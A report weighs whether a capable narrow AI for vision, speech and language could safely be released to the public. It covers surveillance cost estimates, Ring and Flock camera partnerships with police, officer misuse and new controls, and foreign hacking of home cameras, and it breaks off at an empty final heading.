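# Could a capable but narrow AI for vision, speech and language be safely released to the public?

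## The question and the argument on each side

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that performs well at a limited range of tasks and cannot take on arbitrary new ones. Chess programs and the number plate readers at car park barriers are both examples. The AI considered in this report is much more capable than either. It can interpret images and sound and hold a conversation well, but it has no general intelligence and no goals of its own. It is useful mainly for machine perception, which means turning images or sound into usable descriptions, such as the objects in a room, a face, a movement or the words in a recording.

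Whether the public can safely have such a system depends only partly on the system, because governments will get it too. Their existing capabilities are much greater than those of a family buying a household robot, and include sensors, records, legal powers, money, hackers, police and armed forces.

Release means making an AI available outside its developer, and the form of release determines how much of it the developer can later undo. With open weights, the developer publishes the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can recall them. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers, customers send it pictures or sound, and the provider can refuse users or cut them off. A finished device, such as a doorbell camera or a car, contains the model and whatever limits the maker built in.

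A state that wants to combine the tool with its own capabilities needs access to the tool or to data. It can ask a company or a camera owner to cooperate, serve a legal order, buy the tool or the data, or hack its way in. It can also run its own copy, which is easy if the weights are open. A company can refuse a request or challenge an order in court, but it has no control over a private copy and may never learn of a hack.

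### Why release it

Several products that people want still lack good enough machine perception. A household robot has to find a cup before it can pick it up. A driverless car has to notice a child at the kerb, and a security camera has to tell a burglar from a cat, or its false alarms will lead the owner to switch it off. Better perception would benefit a great many people in everyday ways.

Supporters give equal weight to the system's lack of aims. Much of the fear about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue their own goals and work around the people who try to correct them, and a model that labels images has no such goals. It can still make mistakes, which in a car can kill, but this is a product safety problem that engineers can test for and regulators have handled before. Supporters can also question what withholding the tool would achieve, since the cameras and the police already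 exist and somebody else may build the same thing. This argument concerns marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what would have happened without it.

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a forum post on what cheap machine intelligence does to secrecy, goes further and treats the loss of privacy as more or less settled. It predicts that fear of terrorism and of war between great powers will bring in mass surveillance, and that lesser uses will follow. It therefore recommends changing the rules that surveillance will be used to enforce. For example, if everyone on a road drives 20 miles an hour over the posted limit, the road needs a new limit before every vehicle is tracked. The post also wants officials to be monitored for abuse of the system. The weakness of this plan is that the reforms have to come first, and they depend on the same governments that want the surveillance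 agreeing to bind themselves. Commenters under the post doubt that their own governments would agree.

### What a state adds

Opponents of release accept nearly all of this, including that the tool has no plans, but they see danger in what a state adds to it. A man can use the software with a camera to bother his neighbour, while a police force can run it on every camera in a city and detain the people it finds. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, describes AI as extra leverage on whatever assets and authority each party already has, and points out that the government starts with a monopoly on violence. If that is right, giving everybody the tool does not even things out, because those who already have more power gain more from it.

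On this view, a shortage of labour has limited state surveillance. Dwarkesh writes that US agencies can buy, in bulk and without a warrant, the data people give to banks, phone carriers and email providers, but that no agency has the staff to read every message or monitor every camera. This slightly overstates the law, since the Supreme Court in 2018 required a warrant for long runs of phone location records from carriers. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, makes the same point for the American Civil Liberties Union by imagining police officers on every block and in every shop, noting who is with whom and what they carry. This hasn't happened because nobody would pay for that many officers.

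The argument also has a long-term, admittedly speculative version about totalitarianism. Much of the moral progress of recent centuries, such as the end of the slave trade, happened because the public put pressure on those in power. Rulers can ignore that pressure if nobody has a realistic chance of overthrowing them. Staying in power has always required the help of many people, but each task that machines take over reduces the number whose loyalty a regime needs, in the extreme case to one person.

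The full argument assumes AI strong enough to give its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else, which a tool for seeing and hearing would not do. Its point that regimes need people to carry out their orders still applies to narrow AI. Dwarkesh recalls the East German border guards who refused to shoot at their countrymen one night in 1989, and contrasts them with software that will not question an order. But perception software replaces informers, clerks and people watching monitors rather than armed guards, so a regime would depend as much as before on the people who make the arrests. Even in the speculative case of much stronger AI, the likeliest defence is to extend ordinary laws against mass surveillance to cover what AI makes possible.

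### The price of following one car

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) gives dollar figures for the claim that labour has limited surveillance. It calculates the cost of one task, following a car in secret. The paper responds to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. All nine justices of the Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The majority relied on the trespass of attaching the device. Five justices, in separate opinions, also thought that such long monitoring intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, with or without a trespass. Justice Alito gave an economic reason. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory,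 but practical", because four weeks of tailing took a large team and several vehicles, and few cases justified the expense.

Alito gave no figures for the cost of surveillance, so Bankston and Soltani estimated it. An FBI agent's pay and benefits come to about $130,962 a year for 2,600 working hours, or roughly $50 an hour. One agent in one car soon loses the target or attracts notice, so a covert team uses five cars, one for each direction the target might take and one to move ahead. Five agents at $50 each and five cars at $5 each cost $275 an hour. With a radio beeper hidden on the target's car, two agents in one vehicle can follow from a distance, which lowers the cost to between $105 and $113 an hour.

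With a GPS tracker, nobody has to follow the target. Two agents spend an hour fitting the tracker and another hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges about $40 a month. The total is about $240 for any period up to four weeks, which comes to $10 an hour over one day or $0.36 an hour over 28 days. Tracking a phone through its carrier doesn't require fitting a device. At the rates American carriers charged the police in 2009, phone tracking cost between $5.21 an hour (AT&T, for one day) and $0.04 an hour (Sprint, for 28 days).

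Bankston and Soltani draw on two legal scholars to connect cost to law. Harry Surden had argued that the high cost of an intrusion protects people like an unwritten right, which they lose without any vote or judgment when the price falls. Orin Kerr had argued that when technology gives the police new power, courts tighten the rules to restore the earlier balance. Bankston and Soltani add a threshold. They argue that a new method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that the Fourth Amendment should apply, if it costs a tenth or less of the method before it. Under this test, beeper tracking is permitted because the five-car team costs only about two and a half times as much. GPS tracking crosses the threshold because 28 days of beeper tracking cost nearly 300 times as much as 28 days of GPS.

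Bankston and Soltani concede that the factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary". The result can also depend on how long the surveillance lasts. Soltani, in *The Cost of Surveillance*, gives GPS as 28 times cheaper than assigning officers for one day. Over 28 days, officers cost $184,800 and GPS costs $240, a factor of 770. Both ratios are far above ten, so the conclusion about GPS is the same, but a technology closer to the threshold could pass for one period and fail for another. Another objection, which the Supreme Court raised in a 1983 beeper case, is that efficiency does not make policing unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that ordinary gains in efficiency are welcome, and that only a radical gain needs a new legal limit to replace the lost practical one. Their test is a proposal to judges, and courts have other tests.

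One of their examples shows why scale matters more than the hourly rate. At the time of the *Jones* ruling, the FBI had 3,000 GPS trackers running. Covertly following 3,000 people by the old method, with five agents for each person, would have taken 15,000 agents. The Bureau employed 13,785, too few even if they had all worked around the clock on nothing else.

### Ten thousand cameras

The 2014 figures cover the cost of acquiring a location but not of reviewing it afterwards. That omission is fair for location data, since a point on a map takes little review. With video, reviewing is nearly all of the cost, because the cameras are already installed and recording and someone has to watch the footage.

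A city with 10,000 cameras running day and night would produce 240,000 hours of video a day. If each person watched 16 cameras, the most that control-room guidelines usually recommend, the city would need 15,000 hours of watching a day, or about 2,600 full-time staff. Real control rooms often give an operator 20 or more cameras. At $18.28 an hour, the median wage of an American security guard in the 2025 data that O*NET's *National Wages* publishes, wages would come to $274,200 a day, or about $100 million a year, excluding benefits, supervisors and desks.

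The estimate for the machine assumes Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models. Models process data in small units called tokens, and Google charges by the token. According to Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, the model samples one frame a second by default, and a second of video with sound comes to about 100 tokens at low resolution. An hour of video is then 360,000 tokens, and a day of video from all the cameras is 86.4 billion. In late November 2026, the price in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* was $0.30 per million tokens of input, so reading the video costs $25,920 a day. The estimate also assumes that the model writes a 50-token note per camera per minute. Output costs $2.50 per million tokens, which adds $1,800 a day. The total is $27,720 a day, or about $10 million a year, excluding storage, network charges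 and the tokens in the instructions.

That is 9.9 times cheaper than the guards, a hair short of the tenfold rule. A result so close to the line should make anyone suspicious of the assumptions, and they do move it a long way:

| Who or what watches 10,000 cameras | Per camera-hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, one camera each | $18.28 | $4,387,200 | $1.6 billion |
| Guards, 16 cameras each | $1.14 | $274,200 | $100 million |
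| Guards, 100 cameras each | $0.18 | $43,872 | $16 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low resolution | $1.13 | $270,000 | $99 million |
| Flash-Lite, high resolution | $0.33 | $79,560 | $29 million |
| Flash-Lite, low resolution | $0.12 | $27,720 | $10 million |
| Flash-Lite, low resolution, half-price batch rate | $0.06 | $13,860 | $5 million |
| Flash-Lite, one silent frame every ten seconds | $0.01 | about $3,500 | $1.3 million |

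Gemini 4 Neon, a more expensive model at $3 per million input tokens, costs about as much as the guards. The cheaper options are less useful than they seem. Google warns that sampling one frame a second can miss detail in fast action, and recommends higher resolution for fine text and small objects. Low-resolution video might be enough to record that a man in a red coat left by the side door, but it would be a poor way to identify him. The batch rate suits a search through yesterday's recordings better than a live alarm. A guard with 100 cameras can hardly watch them all, and the chance of spotting an incident drops sharply at about that number.

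The tenfold rule therefore doesn't give a clear answer here, although it did for GPS, because "watching a camera" has no fixed standard, unlike "knowing where the car is". The comparison with guards may not be the relevant one anyway, since no city was going to hire 2,600 people to watch screens, and most footage goes unseen until somebody reports a crime. In practice, a service that nobody buys at $100 million becomes one that a city council could budget for at $10 million.

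Dwarkesh estimates that processing footage from 100 million cameras across the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and an open model at 10 cents per million tokens. His sampling works out at the same 100 tokens a second as Google's default, so the two estimates differ almost entirely because of price. At $0.30 per million tokens, his total would be about $95 billion. These present costs are high for a whole country, though they would be low for a single city. He expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold every year, which would reduce his total to $3 billion and then $300 million. Prices for Google's cheapest models have not fallen that way. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 per million input tokens, while the earlier 3.1 version costs $0.25. The newer model may well do more for the money, so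 this does not refute him, but it is a reason to treat his later figures as a forecast.

### Officers, alarms and people who expect to be watched

The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because the ten million dollars pays for descriptions but not for anyone to act on them. If, for illustration, each of the 10,000 cameras raised one false alarm a day and an officer spent 15 minutes on each, the alarms would take up 2,500 officer-hours a day. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, that would cost $125,000 a day, more than four times the bill for the model. Cheap analysis with a middling error rate can therefore make a police force busier without making it better informed. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* describes AI weapon detectors in American schools that flagged notebooks, missed real weapons and caused so much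 confusion that one administrator spoke of the "least safe day". These are anecdotes, and they give no error rate from which to estimate a city's burden.

The shortage of officers protects people more from some uses of surveillance than from others. A state that wanted to punish every case of littering would run out of officers almost at once, but it could find out whom a particular journalist met last month with just a search. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) describes the ability to ask an AI questions about footage in ordinary language, and get answers, as the interesting development. Such a search starts from a target, so it doesn't raise alarms across the rest of the city that officers would have to respond to.

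Another reply is that surveillance can work without any arrest. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from things they are free to do, or might get away with, because they expect somebody to notice. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, makes this its main charge against AI surveillance. Drawing on Jon Penney's book about chilling effects, it lists four causes (surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority) and argues that their effects add up. It imagines something like a speed camera for every rule, which would detect an offence, link it to an official record and issue the fine on the spot. Such a system would need hardly any officers for minor offences. In the essay's one concrete case, which required no arrest, cameras recognised a Chinese debtor at a Beijing crossing, and a large screen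 beside it displayed his face, name and identity number.

The essay's larger claim is about how morals change. Same-sex relationships and cannabis were once both illegal and widely thought immoral. Opinion shifted before the law did, and only because some people had broken the old rules for years and shown that little harm resulted. They could not have shown this if every breach had been punished instantly. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that less privacy helped gay people gain acceptance, partly because others learned how many of them there were and how ordinary they were. The two accounts are compatible if concealment protected people early on and openness helped them later, at a time they chose, which surveillance would not let them do.

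All this is argument, and the July essay reports no measurements of behaviour before and after people learn that a machine is watching. Polling is ambiguous. The Argument, an online magazine, cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 71 per cent of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, 81 per cent were concerned about how companies used it, and 61 per cent doubted that anything they did would make a difference. Such worry could make people cautious, but they could just as easily feel resigned and carry on as before, and an attitude survey cannot show which happens. The little testimony available comes from people who think about surveillance as a hobby, so it is weak evidence of how everyone else behaves. One commenter under *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* describes adding uncharacteristic phrases to online comments so that software cannot match them to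 their author, and the post itself advises readers to start behaving as if somebody were watching.

The chilling effect depends on what people believe the state can see, so a government could produce some of it with dummy cameras and publicity. Releasing a capable tool to the public would make that belief more credible, because everyone with a doorbell camera would know first-hand what the software can do.

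### Would it stay narrow?

The question assumes that an AI can see and converse well and still be narrow. Some systems have stayed narrow, such as driving systems and speech recognisers, which still do little more than turn sound into text. Language models have become broader. Engineers trained them to predict text, but current models work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

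Vision work has been moving towards language models. Google tells developers that its general Gemini models now handle video work that once required specialised ones. It markets Flash-Lite, the model in the camera example, for "high-volume agentic tasks" as well as for translation and simple data processing, so the cheapest convenient model for monitoring a city's cameras can also do office work cheaply. In one mode, Flash-Lite selects which parts of a long video to load, which Google says cuts token use by up to 88 per cent. Google still sells specialised models too, including one for live translation of speech and another for reading text aloud.

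Part of the reason is probably what each system has to produce. A speech recogniser outputs only the words somebody has just spoken, and a driving system outputs only steering and braking. Conversation is the hardest of the proposed AI's abilities to keep narrow, because it has no such limit. To answer whether anyone left a bag on the platform after the last train, a model has to understand bags, trains, leaving and the point of the question. A model that can do this for any question about any scene is already some way towards being general.

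A manufacturer can restore the boundary by building a device that reports only a fixed list of events, such as a person at the door or breaking glass. The model inside may still be general, though, and anyone who has open weights can remove the boundary again. If the model is general, the product's narrowness doesn't assure us that the model has no plans of its own, so its developer has to show this by testing. The worry about states applies even if the model is narrow and has no plans. Dwarkesh expects that by 2028 a government whose preferred companies refuse to help will run an open model instead, which need not be the best available as long as it can take notes on a camera feed.

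## Home security cameras and the police

Millions of homes now have security cameras that use machine perception, and the police have wanted the footage almost from the beginning. Two American companies have handled that demand differently. Ring, which Amazon owns, sells doorbells and cameras to homeowners, so police have to ask the owner for a clip or take a legal order to the company. Flock Safety sells number plate readers mainly to the police, who can search one another's cameras.

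### How a doorbell recognises a visitor

A Ring doorbell normally starts recording a clip when it detects movement. A branch or a passing van can trigger it, so software checks the video for people, parcels and other objects to determine which alert to send to the owner's phone. If the owner has turned on face recognition, the system also compares the visitor's face with a library of saved ones. Face recognition software generally reduces each face to a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and measures how close two lists are. Its makers have to decide how close two faceprints must be to count as a match. A loose threshold produces more false matches, in which the system treats two people as one, while a strict threshold misses more real matches.

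An owner can save up to 50 named faces, according to Ring's help page for the feature, *Familiar Faces*. The alert then reads "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". Ring keeps unnamed faces in a separate list and deletes each one after 30 days if the camera doesn't recognise it again. The video clips stay on Ring's computers for up to 180 days, depending on the owner's settings, and the owner can filter them by person to find every clip of Chris.

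Ring's newer cameras recognise a face at 9 to 13 feet at most, and its older ones at about 6 feet. Masks, sunglasses, dim light and quick movement all interfere. The feature works best on somebody walking straight towards the lens in daylight, which a friend is much more likely to do than a burglar. The main benefit for the owner is probably fewer pointless alerts, since the app can stay silent when a family member comes home. However, Ring recommends keeping alerts on for everybody in case the software confuses two people.

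### Searching video by description

Older video analytics could find only what engineers had trained it to find. Stanley gives the example of a network that learns to tell horses from elephants by processing millions of pictures of each, but can't find a zebra. A vision-language model learns from pictures and text together. It might find a zebra without having processed a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes.

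Developers often build such a search by training a model to convert pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its description have similar lists. The software then converts a typed query into a list and returns the clips with the most similar lists. Ring says only that its Smart Video Search, which it began testing with customers in late 2024, matches text to images. At launch, users could search for animals, packages, people, vehicles, weather and some activities, such as running or jumping, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Ring Smart Video Search*.

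Ring also blocks searches that it considers offensive or harmful. Stanley worries about instructions such as "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood", and a filter like Ring's could block them.

These models still make mistakes that matter for security. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartHome-Bench*, collected 1,203 home-camera videos in categories such as wildlife, baby monitoring and the care of older people, and found significant limits in the models' ability to spot unusual events. *OpenHome* (October 2026) tested 32 vision-language models with 2,254 questions about 1,118 clips. Even the strongest model had difficulty counting and putting events in the right order. An owner would need the correct order to know whether a parcel disappeared before or after the neighbour called. The best closed models had their largest lead over open-weight ones on questions about what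 a person intended, what evidence supported that reading and how the homeowner should respond. A government that ran its own copy of an open model instead of using the best closed ones would therefore lose the most accuracy when judging people's intentions.

### Whether the cameras reduce crime

The best evidence concerns public CCTV, and it is moderately favourable. In a 2019 review, the criminologists Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas pooled 76 evaluations that compared places with cameras to similar places without them, before and after installation. Crime fell by about 13 per cent relative to the comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes in which staff actively watched the screens did better than those that only recorded. Cheap AI monitoring might therefore help too, although the schemes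 with active staff may also have differed from the others in other ways.

The criminologist Matthew Ashby examined 251,195 offences on Britain's railways between 2011 and 2015 to see how useful camera footage was for solving crimes. Investigators had footage in 45 per cent of cases and judged it useful in 29 per cent. For most types of crime, the police solved more of the cases in which they had useful footage. This is a correlation, and railways have far more cameras than residential streets.

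The evidence for doorbells is much weaker. Ring used to promote a 2015 pilot in one Los Angeles neighbourhood, where burglaries fell by 55 per cent after about a tenth of homes received a doorbell. A single neighbourhood has so few burglaries in a few months that chance alone could produce a fall of that size. A North Carolina prosecutor interviewed for *Smile, You're on Neighborhood Watch* had found three obstacles to using the footage to get convictions: it could be too grainy to identify anyone, owners were often unwilling to testify, and it was hard to prove that nobody had edited the clip. This is one lawyer's experience, and better cameras may since have solved the first problem. The argument that the public should have AI doorbells because they reduce burglary relies mostly on evidence about other cameras.

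### Ring's partnerships with the police

Ring sought out the police early and gave departments free cameras to hand out to residents, according to Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025). By 2019 it had partnerships with hundreds of departments and supplied them with talking points and press release templates, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. Officers investigating a crime could privately message nearby owners through the app to ask for footage. In 2021 Ring made the police post these requests publicly instead, a change that ITPro's *Amazon’s Ring now requires police to request doorbell videos publicly* linked to concerns about privacy and racial profiling. Owners could refuse either kind of request, but a public post is easier to ignore than a private message from the police.

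Ring reserved the right to give police video in an emergency without a warrant or the owner's consent, a practice Schneier wrote about in *Ring Gives Videos to Police without a Warrant or User Consent*. In July 2022 Amazon told Senator Ed Markey that it had provided video this way 11 times so far that year.

KERO's *Ring will no longer allow police to request doorbell camera footage* reported that Ring closed the request tool in January 2024 without giving a reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the change. But an exception for emergencies remained, and EFF (2024) doubted that Ring or the police could be trusted to decide what counted as an emergency.

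The retreat lasted about 20 months. WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025) describes Community Requests, which Ring introduced in September 2025 to let police ask users for footage again. The requests go through Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras. In October Ring announced plans to connect the programme to Flock as well. This would have let police who used Flock's software send requests to Ring owners, who would still have chosen whether to share.

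The plan collapsed over an advertisement about a lost dog that Ring ran during the February 2026 Super Bowl. It promoted Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for missing pets in recordings from nearby outdoor cameras, and that Ring had turned on by default. Many viewers, including Markey, saw that a network able to find a dog might one day find a person. Ring and Flock cancelled their integration within days. Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026) quotes Ring as saying that the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Ring added that the connection had never gone live and that Flock had received no customer video.

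The cancellation changed less than the publicity suggested, because Community Requests continues with Axon. It does show that customers can influence a company that sells to households, at least when they notice what it is doing. But most owners didn't hear of Search Party until it had been on by default for months.

### Where Ring does not offer face recognition

By the time of the advertisement, Ring had also launched Familiar Faces. Ring doesn't offer the feature in Illinois, Texas, Quebec, or Portland, Oregon, because of local laws. Biometric Update explains that Illinois and Texas have the strongest biometric privacy laws of any US states, and that courts there have held that large technology companies can be liable for scanning faces without explicit permission. Portland restricts private businesses' use of face recognition.

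The legal difficulty is that the camera has to examine everyone who comes into view to tell friends from strangers. EFF points out that this means taking faceprints of people who haven't consented, such as couriers and children selling biscuits. In reply to EFF's questions, Ring (2025) placed the responsibility for consent on its customers, who see an in-app reminder that the law may require them to obtain it. *Ring faces class-action lawsuit over allegations of automatic facial recognition data storage* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) reports that a Virginia resident has since brought a proposed class action over the feature.

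Ring could easily follow these local bans because its face recognition runs on the company's own computers. It can sell the same doorbell in Chicago and Atlanta and turn the feature off in Chicago. The maker of a downloadable model cannot turn off a feature in one city this way, because users run the model on their own computers.

The foundation also asked whether police could compel Ring to list every camera that had detected a particular face, and whether Amazon had discussed this with them. Ring answered both questions with a single "No" and said it does not train its models on the faces. If that answer is accurate, Ring has no such search today. But it already has the video, software for comparing faces, and a feature that searches many owners' cameras for a dog, so the obstacles are more design and policy than missing technology.

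### Encryption that limits what Ring can hand over

In August 2026 Ring announced a stronger obstacle. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes a scheme in which a camera encrypts its video with a key that changes every five minutes. The owner's phone stores the keys. Ring keeps a copy of each key for 24 hours so that its services can produce alerts, descriptions and search results, and then destroys it. If the owner opens a clip a week later, the phone sends Ring the key again, and Ring keeps it only until the clip is ready to play. Ring cannot fetch a key by itself, because the phone sends one only in response to something the owner does in the app.

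Under Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines*, police need a search warrant to get video, while a subpoena gets them only account details such as a name and address. Ring says it cannot access the video of customers on the new scheme. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Ring would still hand over the encrypted files in response to a valid order, but the police could not play them without the owner's keys. Police can still ask the owner for the video or try to get it from the owner's phone.

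The protection is weaker in the first 24 hours, when Ring's services decrypt video under access rules that Ring wrote and could presumably change, perhaps under a court order. The keys are kept in a sealed part of the system, but the services that analyse the video run outside it. Ring lists moving them inside as possible future work. After 24 hours, the protection no longer depends on Ring's rules, because the company can no longer decrypt the video. Ring began introducing the scheme in stages in September 2026, and it becomes the default only when the rollout is complete.

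Owners can choose end-to-end encryption, so that Ring never has a key. They then lose Video Search, written descriptions and Familiar Faces, because Ring's computers have to process the picture for all three. A model that could do this processing inside the camera could remove much of this trade-off.

### How police share Flock's cameras

Flock's plate readers photograph every passing vehicle and record its plate and appearance, along with the place and time. Watford (2026) reports for the news service Stateline that Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. Police can ask for an alert when a wanted car passes, or search the stored records to find out where a car has been.

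Each agency decides who else may search its plate-reader records. It can share them with particular neighbours, with agencies across its state, or through a national lookup, which may let an officer in a small town trace a car across the country. Some agencies have shared records without realising it. According to a specialist quoted by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, some platforms share broadly by default, and one police chief said he hadn't known that his department had joined a nationwide lookup. Plate readers record everybody, so the police can choose a suspect later and look back, whereas FBI agents had to pick a suspect before using a GPS tracker.

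Police have had real successes with the cameras. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) cites cases involving missing people and suspects in violent crimes, the search for the gunman in a fatal shooting at Brown University, and the arrest of a former officer whom authorities accused of planning a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. A grand jury later declined to charge the former officer. Flock also regularly publishes stories about recovered cars and missing pensioners. These stories show that the cameras can help, but not how many of the cases the police would have solved anyway. Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, argues that communities have a legitimate interest in both effective policing and privacy, and that police departments' own policies are more likely to balance the two than changes by the company.

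### Misuse, mistakes and cancelled contracts

By August 2026 *The Washington Post* had found about 50 cases of officers accused of searching Flock for private reasons, many of them to follow wives, girlfriends or former partners. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes a San Jose officer who looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been. In Georgia, Savannah's police department fired four officers and two civilian employees, and DeKalb County's suspended eight officers, according to WSB-TV. The criminologist Ian Adams told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with police experience could have predicted these "curiosity searches", because officers had misused FBI records in the same way. The earlier misuse is a fair reason to count only part of this risk as new, but Flock can show an officer where somebody parked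 last night, which a check of past offences cannot.

Other searches were official, but the cameras' owners had not agreed to them. In Texas, investigators searched nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Officials said they feared for her safety, but Techdirt reports that internal documents later showed they hoped to bring charges. Immigration searches also reached cameras in states that forbid such use.

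Federal agencies gained access to Flock's system through a pilot programme in 2025. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that Customs and Border Protection had run about 200 searches and Homeland Security Investigations about 175, and that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had also had access. Flock had wrongly told local customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, and it blamed the error on "internal miscommunication". In August 2025 Flock Safety (2025) promised to keep federal users out of its statewide and nationwide lookups. Local officers can still run searches informally for federal colleagues. One of the accusations in Savannah was that an officer had let an outside agency use the city's system.

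Honest use can also go wrong. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint after Flock flagged her car in connection with a homicide. Milwaukee police were no longer interested in the car, but an employee had failed to remove the alert. Newell said officers had already stopped her at gunpoint earlier that week. Flock says its system produces fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts. Her case may not count as such an error, because the camera seems to have read the plate correctly and the mistake was in the police's list, which better machine perception would not have fixed.

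According to DeFlock, a group that campaigns against plate readers, more than 50 agencies or communities cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts, or turned off their cameras, in about the first seven months of 2026. Thousands of agencies still use Flock's network.

### The controls of August 2026

On August 13, 2026 Flock announced new controls, several of which become compulsory by the end of the year. Garrett Langley, its chief executive, said in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails* that communities had "a higher expectation of Flock than maybe even I was holding us to". Each measure addresses a known problem, and each has a gap:

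| Control | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter storage | The recommended period falls from 30 days to 7, with longer storage for evidence in a case | Agencies can choose a longer period, and existing customers can keep theirs |
| Case codes | Officers must link each search to a case | Officers can override this in an emergency, which triggers a review |
| Offence filters | A city can block outside searches for chosen purposes, such as immigration | The filter depends on officers stating their purpose truthfully |
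| Audit software | Every police customer must use a tool that flags unusual searches | No outsider has measured how much misuse it misses |
| Lockouts | Flock suspends a flagged user until an administrator has reviewed the case | The review is internal |

The American Civil Liberties Union has good reason to doubt the filters, because officers easily got around an earlier version. In June 2025 Flock introduced software to block forbidden searches based on the reason an officer typed. ACLU (2026) reports that officers found the software accepted "investigation" and "hehehe" as reasons. Flock replaced the text box with a menu, but officers can still pick an acceptable reason that isn't true.

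The audit tool looks more promising. According to Techlicious, it can detect, for instance, when an officer has searched for one plate under several case numbers. About a third of agencies turned it on while it was optional, and it exposed the misuse in Savannah. Flock cites such discoveries as proof that it works. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent. An independent test could settle this fairly cheaply by planting searches that imitate a stalker's.

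Other critics want the decision taken away from the police. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm challenging plate readers in court, says searches should require a judge's warrant. That raises constitutional questions that a company can't settle by changing its settings. Penalties for unauthorised searches are a simpler matter, but some places lack them. San Jose fired its officer, but prosecutors did not charge him, at least partly because California's law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate-reader data.

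Some states have begun to write their own rules. A Missouri executive order in the autumn of 2026 required monthly audits and a legitimate purpose for each search, and it required records unconnected to an active investigation to be deleted within 30 days. Wyoming legislators considered a stricter bill, under which cameras could capture only the plate and police would have to delete the record within three minutes unless it was relevant to an investigation or a breach of the law. Police could still catch a stolen car as it passed, but they could no longer look up where everyone else had been. Flock says that about 90 per cent of searches take place within a week of the data being collected, so its new seven-day period still allows most searches, while a three-minute limit would end nearly all searches of past records.

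## Home security cameras hacked by foreign armies

While American and Israeli forces were bombing Iran in early 2026, a poultry farmer in northern Israel opened the app for the camera outside his chicken coop and found its menus in Arabic. Hackers had taken over the camera, which had a view of Israeli forces moving along the Lebanese border. Michaels, Peled and Czerny (2026) tell his story in *Video Cameras Are Everywhere—and Now They Are Being Hacked for War*, an October investigation for *The Wall Street Journal*. They cite the consultancy S-RM's estimate that the world has 1.2 billion internet-connected cameras.

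Police may request a clip, but a foreign army that breaks into a camera takes footage without permission, so the owner's right to refuse and the company's policies offer no protection against it.

### Why cameras are easy to break into

Many owners never change their camera's default password, and attackers know the common defaults. Many also never update the firmware, the software built into the device, so flaws remain for years after the maker has released a fix.

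Remote access is another weakness. Many cameras stay in contact with the maker's servers so that owners can watch from their phones. The servers identify each camera by its serial number, and hackers can abuse this service to reach a camera behind a firewall. In *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*, Antoniuk (2026) reports a warning from Ukraine's computer emergency team that the serial numbers of cameras made by Dahua, one of China's largest camera makers, follow predictable patterns. Hackers can therefore guess them in bulk.

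Weak passwords seem to matter most. In the summer of 2026 an unidentified attacker took over about 14,500 Dahua devices in five weeks, mainly in Ukraine and Russia, according to SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia*. SC Media's *Operation CameraSwarm compromises over 14,500 Dahua devices* reports that the attacker took over 12,324 devices, or 85 per cent, through password attacks, 1,923 through old software flaws and 283 through the remote-access service. The attacker's purpose is unknown.

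Paul Marrapese, a security engineer who has studied these weaknesses since 2019, told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 had found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds. Censys, a company that scans the internet, gives a narrower count in *Inside Russia's Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign*. It found more than 87,000 cameras in Ukraine and the countries of the EU and NATO with a flaw that hackers were known to have exploited. Some of those flaws are in other software at the same internet address. When Censys counted only flaws in camera software, the number for the Netherlands fell from almost 2,000 to 541. But the count leaves out cameras whose only weakness is a bad password.

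### From a camera to a missile

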